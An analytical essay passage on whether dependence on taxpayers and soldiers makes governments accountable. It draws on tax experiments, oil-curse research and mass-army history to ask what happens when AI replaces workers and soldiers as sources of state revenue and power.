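*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports more mixed results from an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district on Java, Indonesia, that gets much of its money from oil, gas and central government transfers. One group did an exercise in which they paid a simulated tax to the district and heard how much of its budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The tax exercise made people about five percentage points more willing to monitor the budget. It also raised by about six points the share who used a postcard campaign to signal dissatisfaction with the district head, who faced an election soon afterward. It did not raise the overall share who sent a postcard.

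Paler also gave some people in each group information about how the district spent its money. Many concluded that the government was doing worse than they had thought, and the windfall group cared about misspent money as much as the tax group did. So taxation may make people look more closely, but once they find waste, they seem to object to it regardless of who paid. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that other researchers reran the study's code on its data and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.

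The largest test found no effect of taxation. In *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues told 6,839 people in Ghana and Uganda about a large sum that their government, or in one version nongovernmental organizations, would soon receive. They randomly assigned each person to hear that the money would come from taxes, oil or foreign aid. Participants could then sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, or donate part of their survey payment to watchdog groups. About 60% signed and about half donated, so most cared how officials spent public money. But when the money went to the government, its source made no difference to what they did.

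In that experiment, the tax group only heard a sentence about taxes that everyone would pay. Nobody paid a tax or met a collector, and the tax group was more likely than the others to forget the source of the money by the end of the interview. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), suggests two other explanations. Ghanaians and Ugandans may feel that oil and aid money belongs to them as much as tax money does. They may also not notice how much tax they pay, because most of it is value-added tax included in shop prices.

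Later research supports the second explanation. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (2020), de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues report a survey in which only 7.5% of Ugandans said they paid income tax, although nearly everyone pays tax on purchases. In laboratory games, when direct taxes and purchase taxes were equally visible, both made people more willing to pay to punish a leader who gave them too little. The effect shrank significantly when the researchers hid the tax on purchases. They suggest that governments may rely on hidden taxes partly to avoid this kind of pressure from taxpayers.

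Other experiments have examined what makes taxpayers demanding. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* reports from Uganda that taxation raised people's willingness to punish leaders by 12% overall, and by 30% in the group with the most experience of paying taxes. It attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than failing to gain it. *Accountability and taxation* found stronger demands for accountability when people had both earned the money and held it before it was taxed. A monthly payment from a tax on AI companies would meet neither condition, because the recipients would not have earned or held the taxed profits.

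A government could still persuade people that the profits are theirs. *Owning It* reports experiments in the same two countries in which people who felt more ownership of public revenue made more demands on the government. If that feeling is what matters, citizens might be as protective of AI revenue as they are of their own taxes, as many Ghanaians seem to be of their country's oil.

### What rulers give in return

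None of these experiments measured whether a government gave way, and officials who sit through an angry meeting can still ignore what they hear. In Kananga, officials were pleased enough with the revenue to keep collecting from door to door. Weigel recorded what residents did and believed, but not the roads or services they received in return.

De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues put similar questions to about 500 current and former members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda. The politicians saw little difference between how much tax revenue and oil revenue would benefit the public. If they expected taxpayers to watch their own money more closely, they should have expected tax revenue to benefit the public more. This is some evidence against tax bargaining in those countries, although it shows what politicians believe rather than how they would respond to a tax revolt.

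In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Ross followed countries over time to test two versions of the argument that taxation leads to democracy. One is that higher taxes lead to democracy by themselves, and the other is that taxes do so when they are high relative to the services people get for them. Ross found support only for the second, and concluded that people who push for democracy may want "to get more for their money". By this measure, a government that cuts schools and leaves taxes unchanged has made taxes higher relative to services, just as it would by raising them.

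But economic trouble could produce the same pattern without any bargaining. A government that runs out of money may cut services, and it may also fall because it can no longer pay the army. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* has a similar problem. It finds, using data on 195 countries from 1980 to 2018, that governments which rely more on direct taxes such as income tax tend to be less corrupt, while indirect taxes make little difference. Paying income tax may make citizens stricter with officials, but people may also be more willing to pay it to a government that is already honest.

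The evidence that paying taxes leads people to make demands is therefore stronger than the evidence that those demands lead governments to make concessions. AI would weaken the second effect most. Suppose a government collects nine-tenths of its revenue from a few AI companies. Its citizens might still go to meetings and sign petitions, especially if they believed that the money belonged to them. But the government would lose only a tenth of its revenue if they stopped paying taxes, and much more if one of the companies left.

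## Rulers whose revenue does not come from citizens

Some governments, called rentier states, get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. If rulers make concessions because they need taxpayers' money, rentier states should concede less, and there are enough of them to test this. They are also the closest existing parallel to a government that lives on the profits of AI.

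### Oil money and the state

In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning, a state that receives large rents from abroad. A rent is the part of income that exceeds the cost of production, so a barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump and sells for $70 brings a rent of $60. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to cases where the money goes directly to the state and only a few people take part in earning it. Oil fits this definition well, but coffee does not because growing it takes many farmers, and they or the traders receive the money before the government does.

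*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) collected the reasons why such money might keep rulers in power. Giacomo Luciani had argued that a government with enough oil revenue can tax people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to ask for a say in government. The money also buys loyalty through public jobs, subsidies and contracts. It can weaken groups that used to make demands, as in Kuwait and Qatar, where rulers became less accountable to merchants after the discovery of oil. Oil also pays for soldiers and police. The Republic of Congo's government used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

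Rulers who don't depend on citizens for revenue can still be overthrown. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil money on the military but lost power in the 1979 revolution. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that light taxation explained much about the lack of democracy in the Middle East, because heavy taxes there had set off rural revolts but had never led to pressure for democracy.

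### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the same reasoning to AI that could replace most workers. They argue that such AI, like oil, would take enormous capital to develop, and that a few companies and states would control it. They expect, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that a government funded by AI profits would lose its financial reason to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the government would get no return from funding the school.

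Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to staff the ports, the ministries and the army. AI does not run out, and it could do those jobs. They see two ways to escape, through strong democratic institutions or through an economy in which many people still produce something valuable.

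The argument makes two claims, that rulers with outside income give people less say and that they spend less on people's needs. Evidence from oil states supports the first claim much better than the second.

### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested it with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports, mostly oil and gas, as a share of national income. He asked whether higher exports predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier score. A rise of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much countries differ) in fuel exports went with a drop of 0.49 points. For a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the drop was 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals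 had a similar effect. Exports of food and other crops did not, which fits Beblawi's definition.

In Ross's model, the predicted harm is much greater in poor countries. An oil find worth $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and purchases, the estimated effect shrank by 17%. Government consumption accounted for about 7% of the effect and military spending for about 6%. The apparent benefit of higher taxes for democracy also faded within two or three years. His results fit the idea that untaxed citizens demand less, but the lack of taxes explains only a modest part of the gap between oil states and others.

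Comparisons between countries can mislead if oil states differ from other states in some way the data leave out, such as a long history of monarchy. To get around this, researchers can compare each country only with itself over time. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, as he reported in a footnote. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their study *Natural Resources and Authoritarianism* (2011) on such comparisons. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no sign that countries became less democratic as their oil income grew. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, only eight showed a pattern consistent with a resource curse, while in 19, democracy rose along with resource income.

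Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that most of those two centuries provide little evidence, since no country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalized their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

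They therefore allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980, and found that it hindered democracy only in the later period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also found that the study of 53 countries was flawed because it compared countries such as Venezuela only with their own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but that comparison misses that other countries became much more so.

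The size of the effect depends heavily on the year Andersen and Ross choose for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years with a 1980 break, and by 4.7 points with a 1984 break. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in scores among the main producers. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalization was the cause. Six of the eleven long-standing oil producers in their simplest comparison are in the Middle East, where democracy spread little in those decades, perhaps for reasons other than oil, though their full model allows for regional trends.

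Other studies have not ended the dispute. Lall used statistical estimates to fill gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data, and the results supported Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled existing research and found a meaningful negative association between oil and democracy that varied by region and by countries' institutions.

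Oil income has probably helped some dictatorships survive since governments gained control of it. The case that it destroys democracies is much weaker. Andersen and Ross note that other studies found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no average effect on countries that were already democracies.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before companies found oil off its coast in the late 1960s. The state now takes 78% of oil companies' profits and puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad and is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Governments generally plan to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Norwegians still pay some of the highest taxes in the world. Oil money has supplemented those taxes instead of replacing them, so Norway provides little evidence about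 what happens when a democracy no longer needs its taxpayers.

The Gulf monarchies come closer to that situation. Their citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling, free health care and cheap fuel, and many have government jobs, but they have little or no power to choose their rulers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

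Some oil rulers treat their people much better than others do. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers tend to enrich themselves unless a credible threat of revolt leads them to build a welfare state. Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south.

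Rulers may therefore look after people whose money they don't need if they fear what those people might do. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt it would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI. A ruler who spends out of fear can return to repression once the fear passes, and surveillance and armed drones might make revolt hopeless. If so, how a government treats people who pay no taxes would depend heavily on who controls the police and the army.

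Workers can be essential to an economy and still lack political power, as in the Gulf. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, so both economies would stop without them. But the governments can deport any one of them and employers can hire a replacement, so they have no political rights and far fewer benefits than citizens, whose labor matters much less to the economy.

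The four Gulf states that have introduced a value added tax have not given voters more control over the government in return. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced the tax at 5% in 2018, Bahrain and Oman followed, and Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15% in 2020. Saudi Arabia did start paying cash to poorer households to help offset the cost, a concession but not a political one. Kuwait, which long had the region's most assertive parliament, has no value added tax, and its emir suspended the parliament in 2024.

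This seems to conflict with the theory, but the test is weak. The taxes are recent, the governments still rely heavily on oil, and the experiments in Uganda suggest that shoppers may hardly notice a tax included in the price. Oman plans to tax high incomes from 2028, and people will find that tax harder to overlook.

### How AI income would differ from oil income

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect dictators only when the money reached them. AI income now goes first to private companies that develop models, run data centers or make chips, much as most oil profits went to foreign companies before the 1970s. A government could become an AI rentier by taxing those companies heavily or taking them over. Until it did, the main risk would be the companies' own influence.

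Neither an oil field nor a finished data center can leave the country, but the data center's owner can build the next one somewhere else and book the profits from its software almost anywhere. Irwin and colleagues note that technology companies already avoid tax by transferring ownership of their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that depended on such companies would be less free than an oil monarch, but it would make its concessions to the owners who could leave, as in Bates and Lien's model.

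Many countries might never collect an AI rent. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare today's AI companies with the Western oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The oil companies paid governments for access to oil, whereas AI companies sell to governments, so a state that buys AI from them pays the rent. Some of these companies now market "sovereign" data centers and language models to states that worry about depending on foreigners.

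AI income depends on advanced chips, a lot of electricity, and customers. A state that lived on this income could lose it if a foreign chipmaker stopped selling to it, much as an oil exporter suffers if it can't get equipment for its wells. The need for customers may matter more for ordinary people. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so their revenue does not fall when their own citizens are poor. An AI company that sells mainly to households at home needs those households to have money, and so does a government that taxes the company. That need gives citizens some protection, but they would lose it if most customers were foreigners, other companies or the state itself.

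The number of taxpayers could also fall sharply. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. Frontier models are very expensive to train, but their owners can copy them onto any available hardware almost at once, so a few companies can serve the whole market. Taxing a few companies is easier than taxing millions of households, but the government could lose more revenue if one of them left. Competition might preserve a broad tax base by keeping AI cheap, since the gains would then go to the many businesses and people who use it.

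### What governments tax now

Rich democracies are still far from relying on AI for revenue. In fiscal year 2025, the US federal government got about half of its revenue from individual income tax, a third from payroll taxes and less than a tenth from corporate income tax. It has no general sales tax, although most states do. On average, OECD countries get about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions together, roughly 30% from consumption taxes and about 12% from corporate income tax. Some personal income tax falls on dividends and other investment income, so wages supply somewhat less than half, but they are still the largest source.

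That source would shrink if AI reduced the labor share. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood model the most that a government can collect from taxes on labor. As Irwin and colleagues report it, the maximum as a share of national income is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where 1 − α is the labor share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. The table sets ε to 1 for illustration.

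| Labor share of national income | Most that labor taxes can raise, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 60% | 38% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 9% |

OECD governments now collect about a third of national income in taxes of all kinds. If labor earned 30% of national income, even a 100% tax on that income could not raise as much.

Korinek and Lockwood expect the tax system to change in two stages. As long as people remain the main consumers, governments can rely more on consumption taxes, which discourage investment less than capital taxes do if the rate stays steady. Later, AI systems might use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more chips and robots. A tax on human consumption would not cover that output, so governments would have to tax capital directly.

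Everyone would still pay a consumption tax after wages had mostly disappeared, but many people would be paying it with money from the state, which would weaken their position in tax bargaining. A household that receives $2,000 a month from the state and pays $300 of it back in sales tax is not funding the government. If the household refused to pay the $300, the government could stop the $2,000.

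### Taxing AI

Several economists have proposed taxing AI. Irwin and colleagues favor a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. Companies already charge many customers by the token. With a 10% tax, an AI company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The country where the customer used the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue, and companies could not avoid the tax by moving profits to a tax haven.

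The government would need a reliable count of the tokens, which Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to provide. A cloud company would first try to verify the AI company's count without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system. One difficulty is that the same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Another is that a user who runs a model on a private computer buys no tokens. Countries with powerful AI industries could also try to block the tax.

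The proposal also leaves a large gap, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that businesses buy for their own operations, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on the work they used to do, while the government would lose the accountants' income tax. The exemption therefore undermines one of their main arguments for taxing AI, that tax systems now favor machines over workers.

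Growiec and colleagues think a token tax would matter only for a while. In their model, production needs physical capital and instructions, which can come from people or AI. Once AI can do every essential task, software becomes abundant and the hardware it runs on becomes the bottleneck. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital, so a tax on software raises less and less relative to the economy. They conclude that governments would have to tax the hardware or spread its ownership.

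Owners can avoid taxes on capital by moving it abroad unless governments cooperate. Land can't move, and electricity is easy to measure, so some economists prefer to tax those. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, and that share might take a long time to grow much. They also describe a plan in which countries would cap the production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to everyone as a dividend. Permits are harder to avoid than a tax on profits because companies must pay before they build anything, but the plan requires countries to agree on the cap and monitor one another.

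### Public stakes in AI companies

Governments can also own shares. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, money it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. It took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips. Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies, including the largest chip and AI companies, so Norwegians already receive some AI profits even though Norway has no major AI company.

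A state that received most of its income this way would be almost exactly what Beblawi called a rentier state. Oil seems to have become a political problem after governments took over their oil companies, even though many did so in the name of their people. Public ownership could spread the gains from AI more fairly and still make the government less dependent on the public.

Growiec and colleagues prefer a different form of ownership, universal basic capital, in which each person holds a right to part of the income from capital. One proposal would require large companies to transfer some of their shares to a public fund, in which everyone would receive an equal share. People could not sell their shares in the fund, to keep ownership from soon becoming concentrated again. Korinek and Lockwood see such holdings partly as insurance, because nobody knows how much AI will earn. If AI earned little,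 people would still have their wages, and if it earned a lot, they would already own part of it.

### Living on payments from the state

Kulveit and colleagues' objection that redistribution makes people depend on the state applies to all these plans. This dependence is more serious when a government can easily stop the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half with a veto. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto, but voters were furious, and the next governor won office in 2018 after promising to restore full payments. Alaskans could use their votes to oppose the cut even though the state had no income tax for them to threaten to withhold.

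Personal ownership might give people more security than a yearly payment, because to take it away a government would have to seize property instead of leaving an item out of its budget. Hirschman's reasoning about trade also suggests spreading income across countries, since people who own shares in companies in several countries are less exposed to any one government than people who live on a single national dividend. They would still rely on courts and officials at home to protect what they owned, and a government that controlled the banks could freeze everyone's accounts.

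People who depend on the state for their income can still have political influence. Many retired people in rich democracies live mainly on public pensions and pay little tax, yet politicians are afraid of offending them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger workers, who expect to retire one day, often take their side. Their influence depends on the government continuing to hold elections and respect the results. If the government stopped doing so, pensioners would have little to withhold and would have to hope that workers went on strike or soldiers disobeyed orders.

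## Mass armies and political rights

Rulers have needed soldiers as well as money, and in the two world wars they needed millions of them. Many historians and political scientists think this need helps explain why ordinary people got the vote. A government that had to arm most of its young men, and wanted them to fight well, had good reason to offer them something in return.

### Who fights and who governs

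The German historian Otto Hintze argued in a 1906 lecture that a state's constitution depends heavily on how it organizes for war, and that the pressure of war could favor autocracy. Prussia, open to attack from several sides, built a large standing army and an absolute monarchy to support it. England, protected by the sea, could manage with a navy and a militia, and it kept its parliament.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that the state uses for military purposes. He expected a wide gap between the top and bottom of society where a few knights or professionals did the fighting, and expected that gap to narrow when rulers needed the willing service of many. John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth traced this idea from ancient Athens to the present in *Forged Through Fire* (2016).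 They argued that elites shared power when they needed ordinary people to defend them, and that popular government was fragile when elites did not need them.

France had about 40 million people when the First World War began. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) reports that France drafted 8.2 million men over the whole war, or about 20% of that population. At the peak, more than five million were under arms at once, or over 15% of the population. The United States today has about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4% of its population of about 340 million.

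### Railways and missiles

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) contains figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The table gives the averages for years in which a great power was at war.

| Century | Average size of army | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
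| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew about fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the share of people serving in them hardly changed. That share doubled in the twentieth century, mainly because of the world wars.

Historians often date the mass army to 1793, when revolutionary France declared that the whole nation had a duty to fight. The French army reached 732,000 men the next year, about twice its previous peak but only 2.7% of the population, and the share fell to 1.7% a year later. Under Napoleon the share never exceeded 2.7%, and he let richer men pay substitutes to serve in their place.

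Onorato and colleagues think food was the main limit on army size before railways. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but someone had to carry their supplies, so large armies lived off the land they crossed and had to keep moving. An army of millions would soon have starved. Railways removed this limit, and generals first made major use of them in 1859. Every additional thousand kilometers of track is associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war usually took control of existing lines instead of building more, which makes it less likely that the correlation arose because governments built railways to support big armies. They also note that between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, Britain's army grew by more than 1,200%, while its navy, which had little use for trains, grew by a little over 150%.

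The study also links the growth of rail networks to the spread of universal conscription. European states had conscripted poor men for centuries while letting richer ones buy their way out. Conscription without such exemptions spread mostly in the late nineteenth century.

Mobilization fell again after about 1970, as missiles and guided bombs made it possible to hit distant targets precisely. Great powers with cruise missiles mobilized a share of their population one to three percentage points smaller than the model would otherwise predict. This evidence is much weaker than that on railways, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and the association disappears if both world wars are left out. Nuclear weapons may also have discouraged wars that would need mass armies.

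If Onorato and colleagues are right, governments needed mass armies for only about a century, because of a particular stage in transport technology. They also found that democracies mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population. Governments may have granted rights to get soldiers, but people who already had rights may also have been more willing to serve.

### A promise that soldiers can believe

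Ticchi and Vindigni ask why an elite would give its soldiers the vote when it could offer them money. They assume that a mass army wins only if most of its conscripts make an effort, and that officers cannot fully observe that effort. The elite can motivate the conscripts by promising to tax the rich and share out the proceeds, but it may be tempted to break that promise after the war.

Suppose the elite earns 100 a year and has promised the soldiers 20 of it. If it breaks the promise, the soldiers will not fight in the next war, and defeat will cost the elite half its income forever. At an interest rate of 5%, losing 50 a year forever is as bad as losing 1,000 today. Just after a war, the chance of another one next year might be 10%. The expected loss from breaking the promise is then 100, so the elite pays the 20. After a long peace, the chance might fall to 1% and the expected loss to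 10, so the elite would do better to stop paying. The soldiers can foresee this, so the promise does little to make them fight.

The elite can promise soldiers the vote instead of payments. It has to deliver soon after the war, when another war still seems likely and breaking its word would be dangerous. The new voters are a majority, so they can then set taxes, including in years of peace, when the elite would have stopped paying.

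In this model, elites give up power only when the foreign threat is moderate. If they would lose little in a defeat, they offer soldiers nothing. If defeat would ruin them, they can't risk breaking a promise to the soldiers, so the soldiers believe an offer of money and the elites can keep the vote to themselves. The argument also applies only to mass armies. Ticchi and Vindigni note that early modern wars, fought by professional soldiers, may have destroyed parliaments in continental Europe.

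The model treats the vote as permanent, but US history shows that it may not be. Black soldiers fought for the Union in the Civil War, and General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". The Fifteenth Amendment then barred states from denying men the vote because of their race. By the early 1900s, Southern states had taken the vote away from most Black men through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. The federal government no longer needed their service and did little to stop this. In 1944, during another mass war, the Supreme Court struck down the whites-only primary elections that had kept Black voters out of Southern politics. Ticchi and Vindigni quote a *New York Times* journalist who attributed the decision to the shared sacrifices of wartime.

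### Votes with and without mass armies

Britain in 1918 fits the theory well. Many of the men it had conscripted could not vote, and before the war ended Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30. The electorate rose from 8 million to 21 million. In the United States, President Woodrow Wilson urged the Senate that year to approve women's suffrage as a war measure, and suffragists threatened to reduce their war work if it refused.

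Ticchi and Vindigni use Germany as their example of extreme danger. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, Prussia abolished serfdom and introduced conscription, with up to five years in the army and fourteen in the militia. In the 1880s Germany created public insurance for sickness, accidents and old age, the most advanced in the world. All German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but Prussia dominated the federal government, and its own voting system gave the votes of the rich far more weight. In 1917, as the First World War dragged on, the Kaiser promised Prussians an equal vote once the war ended.

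The Kaiser never had to keep that promise, because Germany lost the war and a revolution overthrew him. Other countries fit the theory badly too. France shared a border with Germany and suffered invasion in 1870, yet its men had been able to vote since a revolution in 1848. Ticchi and Vindigni do not measure danger independently, so a reader can easily decide afterward that a country that widened the vote must have faced moderate danger.

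Many of the countries that widened the vote around the First World War did not fight in it. Ticchi and Vindigni's list includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which were all neutral. They date Norway's reform to 1915, but Norwegian women had won equal voting rights in 1913, before the war. The neutral countries did call up soldiers in case of attack, so the war could have influenced them without fighting. But it cannot explain who could vote before it started. In 1910, 45% of Finland's population and 33% of Norway's could vote, compared with 22% in Germany, which had one of the largest conscript armies in Europe.

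Britain also widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a major war. Ticchi and Vindigni accept that fear of revolution and rivalry within the elite explain those reforms better than war does. New Zealand gave women the vote in peacetime, in 1893. India gave every adult the vote in its 1950 constitution and has always relied on volunteers for its army. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that democracy was slow to take hold in Latin America partly because its wars were too small for governments to need the masses to fight. But Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, has been one of the region's most stable democracies.

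Autocrats have raised mass armies without giving up power. Japan introduced universal conscription in 1873 and did not let all men vote until 1925. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War. Many Soviet peasants hoped the government would dissolve the collective farms as a reward for victory, but it kept them, and nobody could vote it out. Soviet soldiers had other reasons to fight, since the German invaders were killing civilians on an enormous scale and the state shot deserters. Onorato and colleagues point out that equal treatment can motivate soldiers even without democracy. In the 1940s, for example, Chinese Communist soldiers fought for a movement that had taken land from landlords and given it to peasants.

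A mass army is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a broad franchise. The evidence better supports the view that mass war sped up reforms where unions, parties and suffrage movements were already demanding them. Those movements could use wartime service to claim political rights, which soldiers in the Soviet Union had no way to do.

### Taxing the rich

Mass war is more clearly linked to taxes on the rich than to the vote. Before 1914, no country's top income tax rate exceeded 10% and no inheritance tax exceeded 15%, according to the political scientist Kenneth Scheve in Stanford FSI's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Michigan Radio quotes figures that Scheve and David Stasavage collected for the First World War. The top income tax rate rose from 7% to 77% in the United States, and from 2% in 1915 to 50% in 1919 in France. Taxes rose much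 less in countries that stayed neutral or mobilized fewer troops.

Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argued in *The Conscription of Wealth* that people wanted the rich to pay because everybody else had sacrificed so much in the war. A man who stayed home and profited from war contracts seemed to owe something to those in the trenches. Scheve and Stasavage counted a country as mobilizing for mass war if at least 2% of its population was in the military, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's description of the research, also titled *The Conscription of Wealth*. Their later study, *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, compared changes in inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000 between countries that extended the vote or mobilized for war and countries that did not. Extending the vote made little difference, but mass mobilization had a strong effect.

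Governments also had a financial reason to tax the rich, who had the most money, because they had enormous war debts to repay. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) separates this explanation from the argument about fairness by comparing places within one country. The debt was the same for all of Britain, but some towns lost many more men than others. Tchaouchev matched the home addresses of more than 839,000 dead British soldiers to constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point of a constituency's conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. MPs from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who had traditionally opposed them. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too.

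In Britain, voters could therefore make politicians take notice of their losses long after the army sent the survivors home. This is close to what Ticchi and Vindigni's argument predicts, since people who had been given the vote used it to collect compensation in peacetime. Such grievances do not always help democracy, though. Tchaouchev cites research finding that German areas with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right.

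Mass war also raised taxes more in some countries than in others. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) found that it raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* found smaller increases in countries where the war had destroyed much of the capital stock, because governments wanted investors to rebuild it.

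### War with uncrewed weapons

In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) argues that automated forces would end the exchange of votes for military service. He does not expect drones to replace all military personnel soon, but he thinks governments will rely on people less. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, an elite offers soldiers a reward because they might not fight hard otherwise, but autonomous drones need no reward.

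The war in Ukraine shows how far armies are from this. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told *The New York Times* in March 2025 that drones were causing about 70% of casualties on both sides. Yet Ukraine had about 880,000 people in its forces that year, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. If roughly 30 million people live in the territory it controls, its military participation ratio is about 3%. That is higher than Napoleonic France's ratio and above the 2% that Scheve and Stasavage count as mass mobilization. Ukraine lowered the minimum draft age for men from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of soldiers.

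Drones have changed what many of those soldiers do. Anyone moving near the front risks being seen and attacked from the air, so commanders keep fewer people in forward positions. But infantry still have to hold the ground, and a small attack drone typically needs a pilot, someone to prepare its explosives and often a second crew flying a surveillance drone to find the target. Technicians repair the drones and change their radio frequencies when the enemy jams them. Drivers bring up batteries and ammunition, and factory workers build replacements for the huge numbers of drones lost.

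A government that needs many people to fight a war has reason to listen to them, even if it holds no elections during the war. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that weakened two anti-corruption agencies. Crowds that included veterans protested in Kyiv and other cities, and parliament reversed the law nine days later. The European Union, which helps pay for the war, had also objected, so we cannot tell how much the protesters achieved alone.

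AI could reduce the number of people behind the front as well. Some drones in Ukraine already steer themselves for the last stretch to a target if jamming cuts off the pilot. If one operator could supervise a hundred drones, an army would need far fewer pilots, though it would still need people to make and maintain the machines until robots could do that too. Many of those people might be abroad. Ukraine and Russia both use large numbers of Chinese components. A government that buys its weapons from foreign factories has to satisfy its suppliers rather than workers at home.

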